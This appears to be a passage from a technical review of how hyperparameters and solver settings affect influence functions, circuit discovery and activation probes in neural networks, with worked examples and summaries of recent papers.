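Attribution methods can also score things outside the input. Influence functions score every training example for its effect on one prediction, and circuit discovery scores every connection inside the network. Bad settings are harder to notice with these methods than with heatmaps, because a person can check by eye whether a heatmap covers the dog in a photo, but not whether a circuit contains the right 20 of a language model's 32,000 connections.

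### Influence functions and their solvers

The direct way to find out how much a training example matters is to remove it, retrain the network and see how the prediction changes. That takes one retraining per example. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang introduced to deep learning in 2017, estimate the change from the trained network alone. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, give the influence of a training example z on the prediction for a test example z′ as

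−∇f(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where L(z) is the loss on the training example and f(z′) is the model's confidence in the correct answer for the test example. Both gradients are with respect to the network's weights, not the pixels. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how the loss curves in every direction.

Giving training example z more weight pushes the network's parameters along −∇L(z). Multiplying by H⁻¹ gives how far they move before the rest of the training data balances the push, and they move farther in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Multiplying by ∇f(z′) converts this movement into a change in the model's confidence in the correct answer. A positive score means that z increased that confidence.

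The difficulty is H⁻¹. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for ResNet-18, with 11 million weights, it has about 120 trillion entries. A program can't invert such a matrix, but it can multiply H by a vector with a few passes through the network, without ever writing H down. That is enough to search for the vector u that minimizes

½uᵀHu + (λ/2)‖u‖² − uᵀg, with g = ∇f(z′)

The minimum is at u = (H + λI)⁻¹g, and the score of any training example z is the dot product of u with −∇L(z). The λ term, called damping or regularization, is necessary because a neural network's loss can be flat in some directions, which leaves H without an inverse. The loss can also curve downwards, so users usually replace H with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, a related matrix that never has negative curvature.

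So an influence score contains an optimization with a single optimum, like the penalized probe in the second section. Conjugate gradient is the standard solver for such problems, but it needs the whole dataset at every step, as *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) points out. The usual alternative is LiSSA, which estimates H from a random batch of examples:

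u ← u − η((H_batch + λI)u − g)

This is stochastic gradient descent on the objective above. The user has to choose one objective setting, the damping λ, as well as the step size η (many programs take its reciprocal, the scale), the number of steps (the depth) and the batch size.

### How damping changes the ranking

Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss has curvature 1 along the first and 0.001 along the second. The test gradient is (1, 0.1). Training example A has gradient (−1, 0), and training example B has gradient (0, −0.1). The score is 1/(1 + λ) for A and 0.01/(0.001 + λ) for B.

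| Damping λ | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.0 | B |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 5.0 | B |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.91 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.10 | A |

The number of steps also affects whether A or B ranks first. With λ = 0, a step size of 0.5 and both scores starting at zero, A reaches its score of 1 almost immediately, while B has 0.49 after 100 steps, 3.9 after 1,000 and 9.9 after 10,000. B therefore overtakes A somewhere between 100 and 1,000 steps.

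*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) derives the general rule that stopping after J steps of size η adds damping of about 1/(ηJ). Early stopping again acts as a hidden penalty, and the damping it adds can easily exceed the damping the user chose. In the experiments of Wang, Deng and colleagues, the default settings for LiSSA are a λ of 0.001, a scale of 5 (a step size of 0.2) and 1,000 steps. By this rule the hidden damping is 0.005, five times λ, so reducing λ tenfold would lower the total only from 0.006 to 0.0051.

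When Wang, Nguyen and colleagues left out the low-curvature directions, which early stopping neglects, the scores became much worse at predicting the results of retraining. Their remedy, ASTRA, multiplies each step by an easily computed approximation of the inverse Hessian, which evens out the curvature so that the search advances at a similar speed in all directions. It usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. A step size of 0.01 worked for all four datasets with ASTRA. Without it, the best step size was 1 for one dataset, 0.1 for two and 0.01 for the fourth, and the quality of the scores depended heavily on this choice.

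Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, calculate the search settings instead of tuning them. They estimate the largest curvature of H and its trace (the sum of its curvatures). The step size should be 1 / (largest curvature + λ), and the batch size should be about twice the trace divided by the largest curvature. With a smaller batch, LiSSA may fail to converge even if the step size is right. For λ = 5, they recommend 150 steps for ResNet-18 and 2,000 for the language model Mistral 7B. The user still has to choose λ, and less damping requires more steps. By their formula, ResNet-18 would need over 50,000 steps at λ = 0.01.

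### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers often judge these methods by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which they compute for a test example as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a new model on each subset and record its confidence f(z′).
3. For each subset, predict this confidence by adding up the influence scores of the examples in it.
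4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded values.

A score of 1 means the method ordered the subsets perfectly. Calculating the LDS takes a lot of compute, since Wang, Nguyen and colleagues had to fine-tune 1,000 models for their GPT-2 experiment alone. A user with enough compute to do that has much less need for influence functions. So although people can tune an ordinary classifier on held-out data with little compute, they mostly use attribution methods with the settings from the original papers.

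To test whether those settings are good enough, Wang, Deng and colleagues varied them for influence functions and three related methods on a digit classifier, a small ResNet and GPT-2. They used 50 retrained models to compute each LDS. Most methods were sensitive to at least one setting. In one case, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of influence functions with conjugate gradient.

Part of that gain may come from the solver. Their conjugate gradient runs stopped after 10 steps by default, and weak damping makes the problem harder to solve in that many steps. But they also prove, under several assumptions, that a close relative of the LDS rises with λ when λ is small, even if the inverse is exact. Too much damping lowers the LDS because it suppresses the low-curvature directions, so as λ increases, the LDS typically rises to a peak and then falls.

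The best settings did not transfer between tasks. Computing the scores from the model at epoch 5 of its training worked best for the digit classifier but gave poor results for the ResNet. Later epochs sometimes gave a lower LDS, even though the theory assumes a fully trained model. The researchers do not explain this.

The settings also interacted. TRAK, a related method, saves memory by projecting the gradients onto fewer dimensions. Its inventors had found that keeping more dimensions could lower the LDS, even though it preserves more information. Wang, Deng and colleagues trace this to the damping term λ, which TRAK sets to 0 by default. With 8,192 dimensions the matrix is closer to having no inverse, so TRAK does badly if λ is too small, but with a well-chosen λ the higher dimension is better. Someone who varied only the dimension, as Bansal and colleagues varied one setting at a time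 for heatmaps, would have concluded that fewer dimensions are better.

### Choosing the damping without retraining

Wang, Deng and colleagues also propose a way to choose λ without retraining any models. It uses the quantity

ξ = t₂ / √(t₁t₃), where t_k = gᵀ(F + λI)⁻ᵏFg

F approximates the Hessian and is computed from the gradients of the training examples. With damping λ, the gradient's component in a direction of curvature s is multiplied by 1/(s + λ). ξ measures how even these factors are across the directions that matter for the test example. If λ is larger than all the curvatures, the factors are nearly equal and ξ is close to 1. If a few flat directions have much larger factors than the rest, ξ is close to 0. The user computes ξ for a list of candidate values of λ, averages it over some test examples, and picks the λ whose average is closest to 0.5.

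In the two-weight example with F = H, ξ is 0.10 at λ = 0.001, 0.37 at λ = 0.01 and 0.99 at λ = 0.1. The rule would pick λ = 0.01, which is very close to the value at which A and B swap ranks, so a reasonable λ doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking.

The theory behind the rule is incomplete. The researchers prove that more damping still helps as long as another quantity is larger than ξ, but computing that quantity would require retrained models. They use the constant 0.5 instead because it worked in their experiments, and report that 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well.

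The rule was tested with two methods, each on six combinations of dataset, model and projection. The λ it chose generally gave a much higher LDS than no damping, and in many cases that LDS was close to the best possible. A simpler rule, setting λ to a fixed percentile of F's curvatures, did not work consistently for any percentile. The original rule sets only λ, so the user must still choose the projection, the epoch and, with an iterative solver, enough steps to keep the hidden damping small.

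The LDS tests whether the scores predict the effect of removing many examples at once. It doesn't test whether the top-ranked examples are recognizably related to the prediction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked this with language models similar to GPT-2. They trained one model with all the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact and one without them, to confirm that the model had learned the pattern or fact from those sentences. On average the examples with high influence were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern. How many did depended on the pattern, the size of the model and the approximation of the Hessian.

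It is unclear how much a more accurate Hessian helps. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, 2025) found that it consistently improved the scores in a controlled classification task, but Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from a correction that should make one common approximation more accurate.

### Scoring connections

A language model such as GPT-2 consists of attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process each word separately. Each component takes as input the summed outputs of earlier components, so it has a connection from each of them. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections. Circuit discovery is the search for the few that produce a given behaviour, such as completing "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave the bag to" with "Anna".

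Activation patching measures the effect of one connection in three runs:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record how strongly it prefers "Anna" to "Ben".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, for example one in which Anna gives the bag, and record all activations.
3. Run the original prompt again, but let one connection carry its value from the corrupted run.

The score is the change in the model's preference between the first and third runs. Scoring every connection in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts would take about 65 million runs, because each connection needs two runs per prompt.

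Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates all the scores at once. It multiplies the change in a connection's activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the preference with respect to that activation. The approximation is inaccurate where the gradient changes between the two prompts, so a variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between them, as Integrated Gradients does for pixels. The program then averages each connection's score over many prompts and keeps the connections with the largest scores.

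Scoring connections with gradients requires many choices, although it involves no search that could get stuck. The number of prompts and the gradient formula affect how accurate the scores are. The kind of corruption, the choice of mean or median over prompts, and the number of connections to keep change what the circuit represents.

### Circuits from resampled prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how stable such circuits are in three models on three tasks. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from each set of prompts (random samples with replacement, each as large as the original set) and ran EAP-IG on each sample. The mean Jaccard index between pairs of the resulting circuits was 0.561. The table gives the index for each model and task, with the circuit error in brackets. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the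 circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object ("Anna" or "Ben") | 0.67 (11%) | 0.39 (66%) | 0.34 (69%) |
| Naming a later year | – | 0.42 (21%) | 0.33 (21%) |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 (8%) | 0.66 (80%) | 0.69 (75%) |

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because that circuit has only one connection under the default settings. Without that score, the average falls to 0.50.

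Méloux and colleagues suggest a mean index of 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only the one-connection circuit meets it. The threshold is harder for small circuits to meet. Two 200-connection circuits reach 0.8 if they share 178 connections, but two six-connection circuits that share five score only 0.71.

This instability comes partly from the scores, which vary between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the researchers found that a connection's exact patching score typically varied by about half its mean, while its EAP score often varied by more than its mean. If the variation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts leaves a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is accurate enough to identify the strongest connections, but connections with similar scores will often swap ranks around the cutoff.

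### Unstable methods or poor circuits

The researchers then kept the prompts fixed and tested seven configurations of the method, which differed in the gradient formula, the kind of corruption or the aggregation. They compared each circuit with a median circuit computed from all seven. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the indirect-object task, the overlap with the median circuit was as low as 0.071.

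This is weaker evidence than it seems. The circuits for this task have only 3 to 12 connections, and two circuits of nine and six connections that share only one would give 0.071 (1/14). The circuits also disagree with the full model on 69% to 82% of inputs. None of them explains the model's behaviour, so part of the instability comes from the circuits being poor.

But poor circuits can't explain all of the instability. On the task about years, the circuit error was only 20%, but changing the kind of corruption and switching from the sum of the scores to their median still gave an overlap of 0.086. For GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, one configuration had an error of 10% and an overlap of 0.042. This is partly because a circuit of 5 connections can score at most 0.25 against one of 20, but the two also shared only one connection. The subject-verb circuits for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct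 were more stable, with overlaps between 0.53 and 1, even though their errors were about 75%.

The results of a larger experiment look more favourable. When the researchers varied everything at once for GPT-2 small on the task about years, 330 circuits together used only 464 of the network's 32,491 connections. Seven connections appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The method evidently keeps finding the same small region of the network, but different circuits within it.

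Méloux and colleagues distinguish between an unstable estimate and a question with no unique answer. More prompts or a better approximation will make the circuits agree if the estimate is unstable, but if several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, the results will keep differing even with unlimited data. The experiments measure only how much the circuits vary, which either explanation could account for. Repeating the bootstrap with larger sets of prompts would help distinguish them, since sampling noise should shrink while differences between equally good circuits should remain.

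### Different circuits, same computation?

Some direct evidence suggests that different circuits can be genuine alternatives. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five models of different sizes on a task that required copying a token from earlier in the prompt. They extracted 75 circuits with ACDC, a method that removes connections one by one if patching them has little effect. Circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, and so did repeated extractions for the same kind of token. But the connections that seemed specific to one kind also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared across most kinds of token recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

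To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also ran them on small models they had trained to follow two different rules. The tests found different computations in those models. So two circuits with a low Jaccard index may still describe the same mechanism, at least when the same method produced both.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varies the method itself, with less reassuring results. It combines seven kinds of choices into 15,840 configurations for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and their functional agreement was barely better than chance. The paper also summarizes each circuit in a short statement about its size and the layers where it mainly lies. These statements differed for 73% of pairs. Of the two most common statements, one placed the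 behaviour in early layers and the other in late layers.

Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranges from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and considered only the layers, the statements about where a behaviour takes place still differed for 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits.

The choice of evaluation metric made the most difference to these statements, and the random seed, which selected the prompts, made almost none. The small effect of the seed is compatible with the bootstrap results, because new prompts may replace many individual connections and still leave the circuit in the same layers.

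### Methods that aim for stable circuits

Several methods from 2026 try to reduce the instability. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) improve the scores with a method called CEAP. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation, as if the activation changed at a constant rate between the two prompts. CEAP instead multiplies the gradient at each point by the change in activation from that point to the next. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 0.9 in the first half of the path between the prompts and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, and the gradient is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. CEAP gives the true effect, 0.9, while EAP-IG gives 0.5.

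Across four samples of 1,000 prompts each, CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much. CEAP did not help with differences between prompt templates. In GPT-2 small, individual prompts for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups by template, and the two groups' circuits had almost no overlap. Méloux and colleagues had found a fairly high index of 0.80 under paraphrasing, but they did not paraphrase this task, and they compared circuits averaged over many prompts.

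Another approach is to repeat circuit discovery on random subsets of the data. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run it 1,000 times, each time with some prompts deleted at random, and keep a component only if it appears in a large enough share of the runs. They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, adding, removing or replacing up to r examples in the dataset would not change the result. With their default settings for images, r is 1, though other settings allow up to 59.

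On GPT-2 small, the certified circuits were at least as accurate as those from EAP-IG, with 2% to 80% fewer connections. However, the researchers tuned the deletion rate and voting threshold for each language task and report the best combination. The guarantee also covers only changes to the dataset, so a user who switches to another gradient formula may get a different certified circuit.

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) votes over settings instead of prompts. The method computes the scores once, prunes the network with several pairs of thresholds and keeps the connections that remain every time. If each pair were stricter than the last, the vote would return the circuit from the strictest pair, so Parekh combines strict thresholds for components with loose ones for connections, and vice versa. With nine such pairs, the mean Jaccard index between circuits was only about 0.34. In a patching test,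 the consensus components had 57% of the effect of all the components that appeared in any circuit, compared with 20% for an equal number of random ones.

Voting makes circuits more stable almost by construction, since it discards whatever varies from run to run. It can't remove an error that all the runs share, such as a bias in the gradient formula.

Some uses of a circuit don't depend on its exact connections. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to build steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Between two random draws of examples, the circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.77 for one behaviour and 0.58 for another. The steering vectors were still similar, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, because each vector averages over many features and a few different connections hardly change the average.

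## Does a probe's accuracy depend on how the probe was trained?

A probe is easier to check than a heatmap or a circuit because researchers can count how many labelled examples it gets right. Its accuracy does depend on how it was trained. In *geo-eval-harness* (2026), a test suite for models that process satellite images, varying only the penalty on a linear probe's weights changed test accuracy by 11.7 to 38.5 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. But some of the penalties tested were extreme, and most settings matter much less within the range a careful user would try. The type of probe and differences between training and test data often matter more.

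### From activations to accuracy

A language model produces one list of activations for each token (a word or part of a word). If the label applies to a whole text, the researcher has to pool these lists into one, for example by averaging them or keeping only the last. The researcher then fits the probe on one part of the examples, chooses settings using a second part (the validation set) and measures accuracy on a third (the test set).

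| Probe | Score for a text with token activations h₁ to hₙ | How the user finds its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference | (μ₊ − μ₋)·h̄ | Two averages, no search |
| Linear | w·h̄ | Search with a single optimum if there is a penalty |
| Multilayer | Average of w·ReLU(Ahⱼ) over the tokens | Search that may have several optima |
| Attention | Sum of αⱼ(v·hⱼ), with weights α = softmax of the q·hⱼ | Search that may have several optima |

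Here h̄ is the average over the text's tokens, μ₊ is the average of h̄ over texts with the property, and μ₋ is the average over texts without it. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the attention probe, q determines how much each token counts and v determines what that token adds to the score.

The mean-difference probe has no starting point, step size or seed, although its user still chooses the layer, the pooling and the threshold above which a score counts as positive. It is a limiting case of logistic regression. If the penalty doesn't apply to the offset, the direction of w approaches μ₊ − μ₋ as the penalty grows. As the penalty shrinks on separable data, w approaches the maximum-margin direction described in the second section. The penalty therefore sets where the probe falls between one that depends on all examples and one that depends only on those nearest the boundary.

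Researchers usually read high accuracy as evidence that a layer encodes the property. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, make the role of training explicit by splitting the expected cross-entropy into two terms:

expected loss = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(T | R) is the uncertainty about the label T that remains once the activations R are known. KL(p ‖ q) measures how far the probe's probabilities q are from the true ones p. Only the KL term depends on the kind of probe and how it was trained. Because this term is never negative, a badly trained probe can only make a layer look less informative than it is, given enough test data.

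### Learning rate, number of steps and penalty

Zhu and Rudzicz also ran one of the larger sweeps of probe settings. They trained multilayer probes to read each word's part of speech from multilingual BERT, an early language model, in English, French and Spanish. They tested more than 10,000 configurations, with learning rates from 0.000003 to 0.0001, training limits from 1,500 gradient steps to no limit, and weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) from 0 to 1. Each configuration's result is an average over four seeds, so the sweep doesn't show how much results varied between seeds.

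Stopping before about 24,000 steps, or four passes through the data, could lower the quality of the probes, and training for longer hardly improved it. This number depends on the small learning rates, and a probe trained with a larger learning rate would need fewer steps. A weight decay of 0.01 worked better than larger values.

In a more recent sweep, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026, *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*) tried about 100 configurations per dataset for probes that combine all the tokens and layers of a language model. On a set of toxic and harmless prompts, they measured PR-AUC, which is 1 when a probe ranks every toxic prompt above every harmless one. Probes that simply pooled the activations, and probes that learned one importance score per token and layer, scored from about 0.2 to 0.9, depending mainly on the learning rate. A much larger self-attention probe stayed between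 about 0.75 and 0.90.

Many of the low scores probably came from unfinished training. The sweep allowed at most ten passes through the data and learning rates as low as 0.00001. With 5,000 examples in batches of 64, ten passes take about 780 steps, so at the lowest learning rate Adam could move each weight by no more than about 0.008. At the highest rate, 0.001, the limit is about 0.8.

The choice of metric also affects how sensitive a probe seems. Meyoyan and Del Corro varied the inner size of the self-attention probe on a sentiment task, with three runs for each size. Average accuracy ranged from 89.9% to 95.4%, and the largest version's accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.7 points between runs. But the AUROC was between 0.990 and 0.992 for every size. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so it doesn't depend on the classification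 threshold. These probes ordered the sentences almost equally well, so most of the variation in accuracy must have come from where the threshold fell.

Fitting a linear probe with L-BFGS removes the need to choose a learning rate. In *geo-eval-harness*, one L-BFGS fit took less than a quarter of the time of one Adam fit. The whole search was 52 times faster with L-BFGS, because Adam also needed a search over 12 learning rates for every penalty.

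The penalty still needs a search, and the range searched can be too narrow. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026) re-examines models of brain-wave recordings, using linear probes trained to convergence and seven penalties spanning a factor of a million. In 45 of 120 fits, the strongest or weakest penalty performed best on the validation data, so a better one may lie outside that range. The paper's main findings about one of the models, BIOT, still held with these probes, as they had in earlier searches that stopped before convergence.

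### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe can score well by learning the task itself instead of reading an answer the network has already computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this ability by adding a control task. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag, so "dog" might be tagged as a verb wherever it occurred. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to encode these tags, so a probe can only get them right by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

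| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same with 40% dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The most accurate of these probes is also the least selective. It can learn 93.4% of a set of arbitrary labels, so its 97.5% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence of whether ELMo represents parts of speech or only the identity of each word. The linear probe is 0.3 points less accurate on the real task and much worse at memorizing, so its result is more informative about the network.

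Settings that prevent ordinary overfitting did not reliably make probes selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular choice at the time but often did not improve selectivity. Limiting training to between 1,500 and 50,000 steps hardly changed selectivity for parts of speech, even though early stopping implicitly regularizes the probe. A much smaller hidden layer, fewer training sentences or weight decay did help, but only within narrow ranges.

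Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of ten linear probes and ten multilayer ones. The multilayer probes often labelled company names such as "Environmental Systems" as plural, probably because they combined two separate cues, the final "s" and the signs of a proper noun. The linear probes did this less. If that explanation is right, the multilayer probes were computing a distinction themselves.

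*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks differ too much from language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. The paper proposes keeping the real labels, randomizing the representation instead, and measuring how much lower the loss is with the real representation than with the randomized one.

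Zhu and Rudzicz argue that the two approaches have nearly the same theoretical error, and they report that both criteria favour similar settings. Their results support the second claim only weakly. Across configurations, the Spearman correlation between selectivity and the alternative criterion was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They consider this good agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within a single criterion gave equally low correlations. But a user picking the best of thousands of configurations could still get quite different probes under the two criteria. The correlations may be low because many configurations are so close in quality that their order is mostly noise.

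Selectivity can also conflict with other evidence. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe got 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on parts of speech. This made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain anything useful for predicting random labels. If word identity is easy to read from the activations, some of the control accuracy is due to the representation and not the probe.

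An alternative is to count the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in portions, using a probe trained on the earlier portions to encode the next one in fewer bits. A probe that needs many examples to learn the task therefore requires more bits, even if its final accuracy is high. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reports that this measure doesn't require the tuning that selectivity does.

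Researchers still use control tasks, but now adapt them to the specific shortcut they suspect a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model answer directly. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. For one control, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position and trains a probe with the penalty chosen for the real one, so that differences in tuning don't affect the comparison. All 50 real probes outperformed their controls, with AUROC higher by an average of 0.284 on one language model and 0.263 on another.

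### Seeds and architectures

The most thorough evidence on seeds comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used the AdamW optimizer for 1,000 passes through the data, with all the examples in every step. For each type of probe, they trained 100 copies with different seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss, a weighted error rate in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted most.

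The selected seed lowered the test loss by a mean of 0.008 and a median of 0.003 across probe types, compared with the seed that had the median validation loss. Probe type mattered far more. At the median seed, the best type had a test loss of 0.025, while a linear probe on averaged activations had 0.064. That gap is 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed.

The average gain is well above the median, so a few types of probe must have benefited much more than the rest. Some probes that take a maximum over tokens varied especially widely between seeds. Selection reduced the linear probe's loss only from 0.064 to about 0.062, which fits the theory, since the probe's training objective has no separate local minima.

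The 0.003 measures how much it helps to select a seed by validation loss. The seed that did best on the test data was often much better than the selected one, because Kramár and colleagues deliberately used different kinds of prompts for validation and testing, which made validation loss an imperfect guide. Two users who each train a single nonlinear probe could therefore see a difference larger than 0.003.

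Variation between seeds also makes it hard to rank probes that perform similarly. Kramár and colleagues resampled their results to estimate how often one type of probe would beat another if one could choose from 100 seeds for each. Their preferred probe, which takes attention-weighted averages over short windows of text and keeps the highest, beat the linear probes in every resample. It beat a design found by AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs, in only 51% of resamples, so the results don't establish which of the two is better.

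Choices made after training can matter as much as the architecture. An ordinary attention probe had a test error of 3.5%. When the researchers kept its trained weights but used each attention head's highest-scoring token instead of a weighted average, the error rose to 21.9%. For their windowed probe, using the highest-scoring token gave a slightly lower error with 10 attention heads (2.5% against 2.6%) but a clearly higher one with 20 (4.5% against 2.7%).

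### Probes with very few examples

Someone who wants to detect rare misbehaviour may have too few positive examples to spare any for validation. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) therefore fixed the settings in advance for their main results. They trained probes to detect spam from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, a language model, using either a balanced training set or 1,750 negative examples. The large negative set raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average when there were 1 to 10 positive examples, but made no difference when there were 50 to 150.

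This looks like an effect of the amount of data, but a fixed setting can change its meaning when the amount of data changes. Their linear probe uses the common software parameter C, which multiplies the summed loss over the examples. In the notation of the second section, where the loss is an average, the penalty strength is

λ = 1/(Cn)

where n is the number of examples. With C = 1, five positives and five negatives give λ = 0.1, while five positives and 1,750 negatives give λ = 0.0006. Adding the negatives therefore weakens the penalty about 175-fold, and some of the linear probe's gain may come from that.

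Tuning C separately for each training set would separate the two effects. Tyagi and Heimersheim swept C from 0.001 to 10,000 for linear probes and for probes on sparse autoencoder features. For attention probes, they swept weight decay and learning rate. They also repeated the comparison with C chosen by cross-validation, which tests each value on examples held out from fitting. The cross-validation examples came from a separate balanced pool that they did not count in the reported number of positives, so the tuned results used more data than that number indicates.

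With extremely little data, the strength of the penalty may not matter. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark of models that process DNA, found that the ranking of models was almost the same for every C from 0.01 to 100 when the probes had one example per class. With two classes, this follows mathematically if the penalty doesn't apply to the offset, because logistic regression then always puts the boundary halfway between the two examples. Changing C changes the probe's confidence but none of its predictions.

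### Which layer, which model, which probe

Most probing papers draw conclusions by comparing accuracies, and these comparisons can hold even when every accuracy shifts. For example, *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that linear probes on TabPFNv2, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, became much more accurate between layers 8 and 9. The researchers refitted the probes with five penalties and five seeds on 45 datasets. The jump was between 29 and 32 percentage points for every penalty from C = 0.01 to C = 100, so the conclusion about where the information becomes readable doesn't depend on this setting.

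Smaller differences between layers are less reliable. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but selectivity was higher for the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Word identity is probably easier to decode from the first layer, which would raise a probe's accuracy even if the layer didn't represent parts of speech. On a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, even the ranking by selectivity depended on the probe. The first layer's selectivity was higher than the second's with a bilinear probe (6.7 against 6.2) but lower with a multilayer one (−1.0 against 1.4).

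In the same experiments, the choice of probe changed whether a trained or an untrained network scored higher. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer reached 96.6% accuracy and an untrained network reached 96.3%. With a multilayer probe, the untrained network led by 97.1% to 97.0%. Both gaps are too small to take seriously on their own, but someone who reported only the second could conclude that training had added no information about parts of speech. The trained layer had higher selectivity with both probes.

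Rankings of many models also change with the settings, mostly between extreme values. When *GENEB* used all the training data, the rankings at different values of C had an average Spearman correlation of 0.77 and a minimum of 0.44. Neighbouring values of C gave nearly the same order. Changing the kind of classifier had a larger effect in *geo-eval-harness*. The model Panopticon had an average rank of 5.9 with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each image by its most similar training images, and 13.1 with a linear probe. SwinV2-L moved from 32.8 to 15.8 with the same change. The better way to pool the activations also depended on the classifier. With nearest neighbours, using a special summary token scored 4.4 points higher than averaging, but with a linear probe it scored 0.6 points lower.

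Probe types can keep the same ranking across language models if the researcher tunes each one. Meyoyan and Del Corro's tuned self-attention probes beat the scoring probes, which beat simple pooling, on all three models they tested. The ranges in their sweep were wide enough that an untuned comparison could easily have given a different result. It would have favoured self-attention, the type least sensitive to the learning rate.

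*Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends comparing representations over a range of probe complexities and putting more trust in differences that persist across that range. It also recommends comparing representations of the same size where possible, because a smaller one may reach its best accuracy with a simpler probe and so look better if the range is too narrow.

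### The amount of data and the kind of data

A comparison can also change between two runs because the dataset is small. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) estimated how often a statistical test would detect a difference between two probing set-ups. For verb tense, 1,024 test sentences were too few to reliably distinguish BERT from GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, but 4,096 were enough. For detecting swapped words, even 16,384 sentences were not enough to distinguish a linear probe from a small multilayer one, so any ranking of those two probes would have been mostly due to chance.

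A poorly trained probe can make it seem that more training data is needed. At most dataset sizes, BERT and GloVe differed by 3 to 5 points, and Zhu and colleagues' formula gave a recommended training set of between 160,000 and 370,000 sentences. At one size, the measured difference was only 0.9 points, and the recommended number jumped to 4.6 million. Zhu and colleagues attribute such jumps to individual probes that had trained badly.

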